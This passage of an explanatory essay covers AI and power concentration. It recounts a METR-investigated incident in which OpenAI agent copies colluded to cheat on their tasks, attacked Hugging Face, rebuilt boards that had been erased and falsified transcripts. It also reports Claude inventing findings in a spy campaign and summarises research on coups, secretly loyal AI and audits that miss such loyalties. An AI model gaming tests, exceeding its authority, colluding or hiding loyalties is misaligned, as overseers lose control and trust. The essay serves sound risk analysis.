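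Some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own results but would give the rest useful information, whereas Olson would have expected each agent to leave the risky work to others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, who had less to lose. One agent did behave as Olson predicted. It prepared such an experiment, estimated that the risk to its own task outweighed the small benefit, and cancelled it minutes before finishing.

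### Why so many agents joined

METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them soon joined the attack, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one experimental OpenAI model. They had the same training and similar tasks, so they often understood messages with very little context. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had also trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may have led them to treat other agents' requests as instructions. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the training had this effect. Either way, the agents could agree far more easily than 700 human strangers could.

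Copies that agree easily can also make the same mistake. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary by the Redwood investigator, that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task. They assumed that a further check would disqualify anyone who used it. Hundreds of agents therefore worked for days and attacked another company to get around a check that OpenAI was not running.

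### Can agents be the group?

The agents had a common aim, a division of labour, leaders and rules, so they were a group in the ordinary sense. No person gave them the aim of cheating or coordinated them. They were more organised internally than Scattered Spider appears to be.

However, the agents depended on OpenAI for all their computing and had no resources of their own, whereas drug traders who lost a market still had their money and could choose where to go next. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' software had ranked as the main organisers of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process ended them. Activity fell sharply, although a new organiser had appeared by the following day.

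Some of what they built outlasted them. After 13 July, later agents found the main message board and began signing their messages too. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July, and agents had set up new ones within two days. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised boards during training since May, and continued to break into the company's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Removing the members therefore didn't remove the tendency to organise, since new copies of the same or similar models could start again wherever they found a place to write.

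The evidence about numbers is stronger than the evidence about motives. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove confidential details from their report. METR took no payment and says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests.

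The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the breach. One investigator, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". The agents were only trying to pass a test, and the attack stopped within days. But agents could use the same ability to organise for a more harmful aim, whether a person gave them that aim or they arrived at it themselves.

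### Would agents help armed groups work together?

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider militias, terrorists and other non-state groups. They ask whether conflicts other than those between great powers deserve more attention as a source of catastrophe once AI becomes more capable. They define the expected harm from terrorism as the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the severity of a successful attack, then use published research and historical cases to judge whether three developments would raise each factor.

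| Development | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters carry skills out of war zones | Unlikely | Likely, and highly likely as AI advances | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Lowest |

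These terms come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "realistic possibility" means a chance of roughly 40 to 50%. Kempkey and colleagues stress that they judge only whether each factor would rise, not by how much. The same terms would therefore apply whether all three rose by 1%, which would raise expected harm by about 3%, or by 50%, which would more than triple it. The judgements also assume that the groups get access to sufficiently capable AI. If there were only an even chance of that, a 45% probability would fall to about 22%.

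The strength of the evidence varies greatly across the three rows. For the first, the paper cites drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, although the cartels seem so far to have gained human skill from war zones rather than knowledge of AI. For the second, it cites documented plots in which attackers used AI. For the third, it has no case of AI enabling groups to coordinate when they previously could not. It argues that AI could shorten the decades of training, supply and funding relationships that a state needs to build a network of allied militias. The paper's overall conclusion, that these conflicts probably increase the expected harm from terrorism, rests mainly on the first two developments.

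That caution seems right, and the three episodes add little evidence. GTG-1002 was reportedly one state-sponsored group, Sumner worked within one company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no human partners. Agents can replace members inside an organisation, but two militias with different aims would still have to trust each other to share weapons, territory and money. AI could translate their messages or draft an agreement, but neither militia could rely on it to stop the other from breaking the agreement. For now, agents probably help a small group more by letting it do without allies than by helping it find them.

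### How much supervision agents still need

To do without allies, an operator needs agents that work reliably for long periods, but in 2026 agents often still needed help. Sumner had to keep correcting his agents' instructions. Of the agents that read the Hugging Face transcripts for METR, one missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the spies had to check its results.

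Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without a serious mistake, its chance of getting through eight hours is only 43%. If a supervisor catches four out of five mistakes each hour, the chance rises to 85%. But if each hourly check takes five minutes, one person can supervise only 12 agents. If the agents became reliable enough to need a check only every four hours, the same person could supervise 48. Better reliability would therefore increase the number of agents one person can supervise as well as the quality of their work.

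Agents can do some of the checking themselves, as they did for Sumner. If two reviewers each miss a fifth of all faults and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If the reviewers are copies of the same model and miss the same faults, the figure could be as high as 20%. Sumner also had tests that did not rely on Claude's judgement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such check on their assumption about the scoring, and adding hundreds more copies did not correct it.

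At their present reliability, AI agents with few supervisors add more to the power to disrupt than to the power to govern, because disruption can succeed despite frequent errors. GTG-1002 could fail against most of its 30 targets and still obtain secrets from the rest, since failed intrusions did it little harm until Anthropic noticed them. A tax office that relied on agents with the same success rate would soon anger thousands of taxpayers and collect very little revenue.

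## AI-enabled coups: seizing a state with few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar fear that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state illegitimately, including an established democracy. Their paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, considers what might happen once AI can run a tax office and an army. AI agents that make frequent mistakes can't run the first, let alone the second. No such coup has happened, so the three argue from history and reasoning.

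### Why plotters need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and a ruler cannot govern if too many do.

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In a military coup, officers use force or the threat of it to remove a government. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela. Mature democracies rarely experience military coups, but Tom Davidson thinks they look much less secure against executive ones (AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*).

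Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to succeed, because few of them want to fight their own side and most want to end up with the winner. In an army of 100 battalions, for example, ten might join a plot, seize the radio station and announce that the generals support them. If the other 90 commanders knew that they all opposed the plot, they could easily defeat it. But each has to decide without knowing what the others will do, and it is dangerous to ask, so the majority cannot coordinate in time and the plotters win.

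Coup leaders still need cooperation after they seize power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and employees would remove this check, because strikes and resignations would no longer stop the government from functioning.

The networks in the earlier cases gained power by attracting people who were free to leave. Silk Road needed thousands of buyers and sellers, and Nepal's protesters needed a crowd. A ruler with an AI workforce would instead gain power by no longer needing other people.

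Automation would also make obedience all-or-nothing. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 90% chance of obeying an illegal order, about 900 will obey. If 1,000 robots run copies of one model that has a 90% chance of obeying, there is a 90% chance that they all obey and a 10% chance that none do. A model that reliably refused illegal orders could therefore be a better safeguard than human soldiers, but whoever trains the model decides whether it refuses.

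### What AI would have to do

The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. It must also control robots that can replace soldiers and labourers. Forethought acknowledges that AI was far from this capable in April 2025. The AI agents of 2026 still need supervision.

Forethought calculates that companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such AI by 2030, if each were as efficient as a human brain. The number depends heavily on that assumption. If expert-level AI needed a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, companies could run a million copies instead of a billion, which is still more than the number of soldiers in most armies. Forethought also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

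AI-enabled coups are a danger whether or not people learn to make AI reliably do what they want. If they do learn, a leader can make AI serve him in a coup. If they only think they have, he may attempt a coup with AI that has aims of its own, and he may rule until it removes him.

### Loyalty to one leader

The simplest route to a coup is for a head of state, a senior officer or the head of an AI company to openly replace staff with AI systems that put his orders first. Forethought calls this singular loyalty. He may want it for ordinary reasons, such as getting his policies carried out faster, long before he thinks of seizing power.

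In one of Forethought's examples, a government hurries to replace soldiers with robots as tension rises between two countries, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP that this alone could be enough for a coup, because a president with a loyal robot army doesn't need a superhuman strategist.

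Davidson suggests that a coup might need the loyalty of only 10% of the robots if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. As in the example of the 100 battalions, the majority would stay out, but because of their programming rather than uncertainty. A rule that military AI must not intervene at home could therefore help a plotter who had exempted a tenth of the machines from it.

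Forethought proposes that AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. No one person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Human officers could each control a small group of machines, or a large group could need approval from several officials before acting on an order. The machines should also have a remote off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

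Following the law can be difficult in a crisis, because two authorities may disagree about what the law is. It may not always be desirable either. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the United States exists because its founders illegally broke away from Britain. Davidson accepted that strict legal obedience might lock in too much, and suggested that AI could instead predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith.

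Filan's objection points to a drawback of automating an army at all. Human soldiers can decide what to do in an unforeseen crisis when it comes, but the developers of a robot army have to settle much of that in advance, even if they never discuss it.

### Secret loyalties

The head of an AI company has no legal claim to command an army, so he would have to hide his control. He could do so through a secret loyalty, which is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Such a system would work normally for its users while advancing the interests of whoever planted the loyalty.

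Forethought expects the greatest danger to come once AI does most AI research. Without involving any employee, a chief executive could then order his company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, including any that design or control weapons. An audit just before the armed forces bought the weapons might come too late, because the AI systems that built the weapons could have designed them to pass.

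Companies also keep records of training data and old versions of their models, and an auditor might use them to discover a plot years later. Davidson therefore thinks a company coup faces a much higher technical hurdle than a coup by a head of state, who can demand obedience openly.

Researchers have begun to test how well audits detect secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that auditors who could only interact with a model mostly missed a loyalty planted in fairly small open-weight models, but checks of the training data could still expose it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* gives a more hopeful assessment, that audits of this kind could probably catch a secret loyalty today.

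The two may not conflict, because Lamerton and Roger studied a loyalty that appeared only in narrow circumstances. If a loyalty appears in one conversation in 1,000, auditors who test the model 300 times have about a 26% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in one in 100, the chance is 95%. A loyalty that could help run a coup would probably have to influence far more of a model's behaviour than the one in the experiment, giving auditors more chances to notice it. But a more capable model could also be better at recognising a test.

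Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a way to compare secret loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses most concern about loyalties that activate in many situations or leave the model free to choose among many actions. The 2026 experiment did not test either kind.

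Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, also mention a leading AI model in public use that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model favoured an individual, but a secret loyalty also requires that someone planted it deliberately and kept quiet about it.

Forethought recommends giving auditors access to a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Different human teams should control different stages of development, even when AI could do all the work. A company should also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that others can detect later tampering. These precautions have to bind the chief executive too, which is unusual because company security normally protects management from everyone else.

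Buying weapons from several suppliers would also help, unless the suppliers all use the same company's AI to design them. A secret loyalty in that AI could then end up in every supplier's weapons, just as reviewers that are copies of one model can miss the same faults. Forethought therefore wants both the weapons and the AI that designs them to come from several companies.

### Exclusive access

A plotter who cannot place loyal AI inside the state might still have much better AI than anyone else. Forethought expects fewer organisations to be able to afford the most advanced AI, and a government might merge those that remain. Executives within these organisations may withhold dangerous abilities from the public and even from their own staff, while demanding unrestricted access for themselves. Heads of state and military leaders could do the same on grounds of national security.

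The advantage of early access depends on how fast AI improves. A company that uses a model internally for six months before releasing it has a lead of six months' progress. If AI research speeds up tenfold, the same delay gives it a lead equal to five years of progress at the old rate.

A group with such a lead could hack military robots, disabling some and taking over others. It could also design weapons and have robots build them in secret. In another of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack an AI system that the whole army relies on for advice. They use it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. In the example of the 100 battalions, the plotters would no longer depend on the other commanders believing the radio, because the AI system that advises those commanders would confirm the false claim.

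The main safeguard Forethought proposes is sharing powerful AI with several independent parties, such as auditors and representatives of the legislature. It also recommends that companies disclose what their AI can do and who is using large amounts of computing power, and that the law protect employees who report a plot. It advises governments against merging AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

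Exclusive access makes both kinds of loyalty easier to obtain. A president could ask a superhuman adviser how to get loyal AI into the army, and a chief executive could use superior research AI to hide an AI system's loyalty from auditors. A secretly loyal system can also create exclusive access by using its full abilities for the person it serves and giving everyone else slightly worse advice.

### Project Prometheus, step by step

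One of Forethought's invented scenarios combines all these dangers. In 2030 the US government launches Project Prometheus to develop AI far beyond human ability, and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. He comes to fear that defence officials will turn the technology into a weapon, and his AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves takes over.

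| Step in the scenario | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The government merges advanced AI development into one project and gives Reeves broad authority | Several projects continue, or no single person gets that much authority |
| Reeves replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him | Staff report him, or human teams keep control of separate stages |
| The AI plants a loyalty to him in all later systems | The AI refuses, or the loyalty fails to carry over |
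| Security tests find nothing | Auditors check training data and code as well as the finished systems |
| The armed forces install the systems in drones, tanks and communications | They buy from several independent suppliers, or the equipment is too varied for one person to control |
| Robots surround the White House, and Reeves declares himself head of state | Officers use an off switch, or human units resist |

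If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones had, the whole sequence would have a 26% chance. At 50% each, the chance would be under 2%. A detailed story can therefore feel much more probable than it is. But success at the first step would improve Reeves's chances at the fourth and fifth, because a project far ahead of everyone else would be harder to audit and more likely to become the army's only supplier.

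The fifth step looks like the weakest. Davidson told AXRP that a modern army would use hundreds of different AI systems in hundreds of kinds of equipment, and that it might be very hard to make them all secretly obey one master. Armed forces already look for sabotage by foreign spies, and contractors might notice flaws in the designs. He thinks this uncertainty gives some reason for hope.

The third step also depends on whether developers train AI early on to refuse any help with secret loyalties, as Forethought recommends. Reeves needed AI both to suggest the plan and to carry it out. An executive who could retrain the model could still get around such training, but he would have to act deliberately and leave evidence.

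Forethought also warns that a successful plotter could stay in power indefinitely. He could replace even his closest allies with AI, removing the rivals inside the regime who have ended many dictatorships. Such a regime would be more stable than anything Conti or Nepal's protesters achieved, but its machines would still need chips, spare parts and electricity. Until robots could supply all of these, the people who did would keep some power over him.

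### Concentration without a coup

A small group could also gain extreme power without anyone breaking the law. Hadshar has written separately about gradual routes to what she calls extreme power concentration. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could compress a century of technological change into a decade. Courts and parliaments would then have to respond to new concentrations of power much faster than they usually do.

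Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a related argument, known as gradual disempowerment, in which nobody needs to plan a takeover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument of this kind. Economies, states and cultures currently need people's labour, thought and consent. As AI replaces these, people lose the influence they have through strikes, spending and votes.

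Part of this could happen without superhuman AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI sharply reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. A government that once needed thousands of informers can watch more people with fewer staff, which leaves fewer people who might refuse to take part. AI makes it cheaper to rule this way, though it doesn't create the wish to do so.

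A government that could rely on taxes from a few AI companies could also lose its financial reason to keep citizens prosperous. Forethought compares this to countries that depend on oil or mineral revenue, whose governments often become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes. Voters might keep all their legal rights and still find it harder to resist a later coup.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing decisions to AI does not in itself make people powerless. They may still be able to replace the system or take the decisions back, as long as those options remain realistic. A ministry that automates its work can reverse the change if it keeps trained staff, but not once nobody there knows the job.

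A coup and a gradual loss of influence call for different precautions. Off switches and audits can stop a plotter, but they do little about a slow change that is legal at every step and that most people welcome.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

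The category closest to this section is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Its average severity was 3.47 out of 5, just below three risks that scored 3.49. Experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures, and 11% if they made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. When all participants chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

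By these averages, pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from concentrated power by about two fifths, and the chance from competition between AI developers by nearly three fifths, from 16.6% to 7%. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often also the best placed to profit from it.

The 18% estimate is for a category that includes economic inequality, and both "authoritarian lock-in" and a financial loss of more than $100 billion count as catastrophes. It therefore isn't an estimate of the chance of a coup, and two experts could both answer 18% while imagining completely different events.

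The experts agreed that people who use AI are extremely vulnerable to this risk, but they differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes are. The 95% confidence interval for their average estimate runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. Saeri and colleagues think such estimates are especially hard to make for risks like this one, which have no historical record.

People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The survey is therefore better evidence that many specialists take the risk of concentrated power seriously than it is of how likely a catastrophe is.

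### Would rivals stop a plotter?

If several companies have AI of similar quality, each could help expose or resist a plot by another. Davidson told AXRP that two independent companies might provide much of the possible protection. Their systems could audit each other, or one company's AI could control a robot that the other company's AI could switch off.

Forethought agrees that a single leading AI project is much more dangerous than several, but sees a serious risk even with several. A president who commands the army's robots also decides what software they run, so citizens can't install their own AI on the robots, even if it is equally good. Competing companies may also have little bargaining power if a government demands AI without safeguards. Competition between AI companies therefore seems to protect a country better against a coup by a company's chief executive than against one by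 a head of state.

Davidson could not think of a weapons manufacturer that had used its own products to stage a coup at home. He explains this partly by manufacturers' need for soldiers to operate the weapons, and partly by the number of suppliers who would have to conspire. Fully autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, but several suppliers would still have to conspire as long as governments bought from multiple companies whose systems were truly independent.

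### Would the abilities arrive together?

Most of the scenarios require several abilities at once, and AI has not improved equally at all of them. Davidson was surprised by research in which AI persuaded people about as well as the most persuasive humans. He expects strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while the results of a political strategy may take years to appear and may have many causes.

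Uneven progress could give defenders time. If AI becomes good at finding security flaws years before robots can replace soldiers, an army can repair its systems before they are worth hijacking. Uneven progress could also leave defenders worse off, if an army deploys obedient robots before anyone has found a dependable way to detect secret loyalties in them.

Forethought replies that AI capable of doing AI research could speed up progress so much that all the dangerous abilities appear at around the same time. This is more convincing for software abilities than for those that need factories. Even with better designs, a million robots would take time to build, and other people could notice the materials and sites required.

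The objection also does little to rule out a coup by a president who openly demands loyal robots. He would need robots that can fight and software that obeys him, but not superhuman persuasion or hacking. If these abilities arrive at different times, this kind of coup may become possible before the others.

### Can institutions adapt?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think institutions could reduce the risk to very low levels by acting early, partly because almost nobody wants someone else to seize power. Even a general who might support his own coup has reason to support rules that prevent other people's. Many potential plotters may also be opportunists who would try only if they had an easy chance, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove might prevent many attempts.

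Existing habits also make a coup harder. American soldiers are trained to be loyal to the constitution, and employees of AI companies talk to outsiders. On AXRP, Filan suggested that staff who move between companies make large secrets harder to keep. Davidson agreed that a company couldn't simply tell its whole workforce to keep quiet about a coup. But this protection would weaken as AI took over the employees' work.

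Fear of its own AI might deter a company from attempting a coup, because an AI that can hide a loyalty from auditors might also be hiding aims from the company. Filan argued that an executive with a comfortable life would not accept even a one-in-20 chance of handing power to hostile AI. Davidson replied that a company already willing to deploy a model widely must have accepted most of that risk. He conceded that a plotter would have to push his AI into the armed forces faster than he otherwise would, which gives a cautious executive a reason to hesitate.

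War is probably the most serious threat to these defences. Forethought expects governments to relax their checks when they fear losing to a rival, and warnings about a coup may then seem theoretical. Governments might accept a safeguard that slows deployment by a year in peacetime, but drop it in the first week of a war. This is why Forethought wants research into safeguards that cause little delay or loss of productivity.

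Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at around 10%, a number he calls "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will control the most powerful AI, but less likely that an executive will take an outrageous step, such as planting a secret loyalty in the AI, or that the plan will then work. If those two doubtful steps each had a 40% chance, the chance of both would be 16%, before allowing for the other steps. He added that his 10% estimate should perhaps be higher, because a coup could come through either a company or a president.

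### Who should have access?

Sharing powerful AI widely makes a coup harder because other people can use it to defend themselves, but it also gives terrorists and criminals the same abilities. Kempkey and colleagues worry about small groups gaining access to capable AI, while Forethought worries about what happens if everyone except a small group loses access.

An invented example shows how the two risks change with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose each has a 1% chance of letting the AI reach a terrorist group and a 10% chance of being willing to join a coup, which can succeed only if all of them join.

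| Organisations with access | Chance of a coup | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 63% |

Adding a second organisation provides most of the protection against a coup, while each further one increases the chance of a leak. The best number in this example is therefore small but greater than one, which supports Forethought's proposal to share dangerous AI with a limited set of trusted parties rather than with one person or everybody. In reality, a coup and a leak would not be equally harmful, so someone who thinks a coup would be ten times as bad as a leak should accept more organisations than someone who thinks the opposite.

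Forethought also wants access to depend on what the AI can do:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, under supervision, and others later |
| AI research | Employees of AI companies and their auditors |
| Political and business strategy | The public where possible, otherwise company staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

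These categories help, but they overlap. Someone who protects a power station has to find the same flaws as someone who wants to attack it. An AI model that is good at strategy may also be good at hacking, so a company would have to share the first ability while reliably blocking the second. Denying access to everyone isn't a complete answer either, because if one person can get round the block, that person has exclusive access.

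Davidson ranks coups above AI-assisted terrorism as a danger, although he told AXRP that he hadn't compared them in depth. He argues that many people want more power and some of them will control advanced AI by default, whereas very few people want to kill everyone, and governments and companies share an interest in stopping them. He is less sure whether, past a certain point, it will be necessary to prevent the release of open-weight models. That depends on how far they lag behind the best closed models and how quickly defences improve.

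His ranking supports erring towards wider access, but only if the additional holders would resist a plot. In the invented example, five organisations almost eliminate the chance of a coup because each decides independently, but five government agencies may offer no more protection than one if the same president can dismiss all their heads.

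## Frontier AI companies: cheap coordination and scarce inputs

The number of organisations that control powerful AI depends on economics as well as rules about access. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the most capable models, known as frontier models, and rent them to customers. If those models make coordination cheap, small organisations might take work from large ones, or large ones might grow larger. Coase showed that cheaper communication can have either effect. Three recent papers apply his question to AI agents and reach different answers.

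### Why large firms might break up

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect large firms to become less dominant in fields where knowledge changes quickly. A company would buy work from many small providers instead of running its own departments, and each provider would have an AI agent that specialises in one job. A customer would state a goal, a protocol (a shared set of rules for exchanging requests) would turn it into tasks, and the agents would compete to do them.

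Klein and Wieczorek divide the total cost of coordination into integration, verification and governance. Integration means keeping the connections between providers working. A shared protocol lowers this cost, as a chat server does for its members, so it grows with the number of providers, *n*, instead of roughly with *n*². Governance means keeping records and applying rules, and they assume its cost rises with the number of tasks either way. Their conclusion therefore depends on verification, or checking that the work is right.

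They put the cost of checking a task that involves *k* providers at *bk*<sup>γ</sup> + *dqk*², where *b* and *d* are constants. The *bk*<sup>γ</sup> term covers checks on each provider's own work, and γ is below 1 if providers can share the same tests. The *dqk*² term covers checks on work that has to agree with other providers' work, and *q* measures how often such agreement is needed.

Suppose *b* and *d* are both 1 and γ is 0.5. If the providers' results never have to agree, moving from 4 providers to 16 raises the cost of checking from 2 to 4. If *q* is just 0.05, the cost rises from 2.8 to 16.8. Splitting up the work is therefore plausible for market research, where one weak contribution doesn't spoil the others, but much less so for a bank's central ledger, where every entry has to match. Klein and Wieczorek exclude cases like the ledger.

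AI also makes it cheaper to supervise staff, which should help large firms. Klein and Wieczorek accept this objection for logistics and manufacturing, where methods are fairly stable, but they think the cost of keeping up with changes matters more in law, medicine and software. If it costs 1 million a year to keep a legal research agent current, a firm that builds its own pays all of it, while a specialist with 200 clients can cover it by charging each of them 5,000.

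The evidence for this is thin. Klein and Wieczorek offer anecdotes about software tools that are easy to connect, and they assume that γ is below 1 rather than deriving it. They also disclose that they founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for the kind of business they describe.

Even if they are right about firm size, power might not spread. They expect a small number of very large companies to run the shared layer through which thousands of specialists find work. A company that controls the specialists' identities, rankings and prices could decide who gets work. There would then be more firms, but fewer people might be making the decisions that matter.

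Liability for mistakes also favours established companies. Klein and Wieczorek define the cost of an agent's action as its computing cost plus the expected cost of an error. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a contract mistake that would cost 200,000, the expected loss is 2,000, however cheap computing becomes. The customer will want a supplier that can cover such a loss and that a court can find. An anonymous group can offer neither, except perhaps by leaving a large deposit with someone the customer trusts, as merchants do on the guarantee markets.

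A small staff can already serve a very large public. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook bought it for $19 billion in 2014. But small teams don't necessarily spread power, since a larger company can buy a successful one.

### Why one firm might enter many markets

Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the limits on the growth of human firms may not apply to AI agents. These firms stop growing partly because people can pass on only some of what they know, and because employees have interests of their own. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and may not need the same incentives to work.

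Their chapter, a survey of research with no single formula, describes two ways AI could make firms larger. The first is a feedback loop in which a firm uses data from its agents' work to improve all of them, so a firm with more agents learns faster than a smaller rival. The second is a fall in the cost of keeping very different skills in one organisation, which would let a firm use what it learns in one market to enter another.

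For the second of these, Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge their skills or split them up. As the cost of holding many skills falls, the economy can switch suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

A simplified example, which is not their model, shows why the change might be sudden. Ten firms each serve one market. Any two of them would gain 3 a year by sharing their skills, but managing the two businesses together would cost 4, so nobody merges. If AI lowers that cost to 3.5, there are still no mergers, but at 2 each of the 45 possible pairs would gain a net 1, giving all ten firms a reason to join. The example exaggerates the effect by making every pair alike. Real businesses differ, so some would probably merge long before others.

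Hadfield and Koh stress that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. Separate firms, however, may not act independently. Experiments have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, and there is evidence of this from German petrol stations. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that one supplier could sell many competing firms agents that are good at sustaining high prices. The supplier would then shape how all of them compete, even though each firm would still set its own prices.

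### How well copies of an AI work together

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer a way to reconcile the two predictions. They work at Google DeepMind, and Koh also co-wrote the chapter with Hadfield. They distinguish competence, meaning how well a worker does a task, from coordination, meaning how well workers combine their efforts as the team grows. In their illustrative economy, the output per worker of a firm with *m* workers is

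*L* × *e*<sup>1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)</sup> × (1 + *m*)<sup>*c*</sup> × 1/(1 + *m*)

*L* is the team's competence. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The term with *c*, the average coordination score, is the benefit each worker gets from colleagues. Dividing by 1 + *m* represents the attention that workers lose as the team grows. Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers.

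| Coordination score | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The formula for the best firm size does not include competence, so an AI that becomes ten times better at coding makes a firm of six more productive but gives it no reason to take on a seventh worker. But a small improvement in coordination, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the best size more than ten times as large.

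The example also shows how a team of people can outperform an AI that is better than the average person. Six coders each score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, while six writers have the opposite scores. Because a firm needs both skills, Imas and colleagues measure competence with a type of average that heavily penalises a low score in either skill. A coder or writer alone scores 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each scores 5. Copies of one AI all have the same weaknesses, so they can't make up for each other's.

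Once AI's coordination score passes 1, a larger AI firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently large market, almost all production then moves to firms about as large as the market. When the score is below 1, every firm's share shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

In the model, a giant AI firm's costs grow roughly with its output raised to the power 1/*c*. If *c* is 1.25, that power is 0.8, and splitting the same output equally among ten firms would cost about 58% more than leaving it with one, so rivals could not compete on price. Human firms can survive in niche markets that are too small for this advantage to matter. Beyond the threshold, the giant firm may eventually need fewer agents too, because each agent produces more and demand is limited.

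The change could be abrupt for workers. In one version of the example, Imas and colleagues gradually raise the AI's coordination score from 0.80. At about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once. They would also lose the leverage of a strike. In another version, people and AI work in the same firms, and employers replace the people gradually.

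### Where AI stands today

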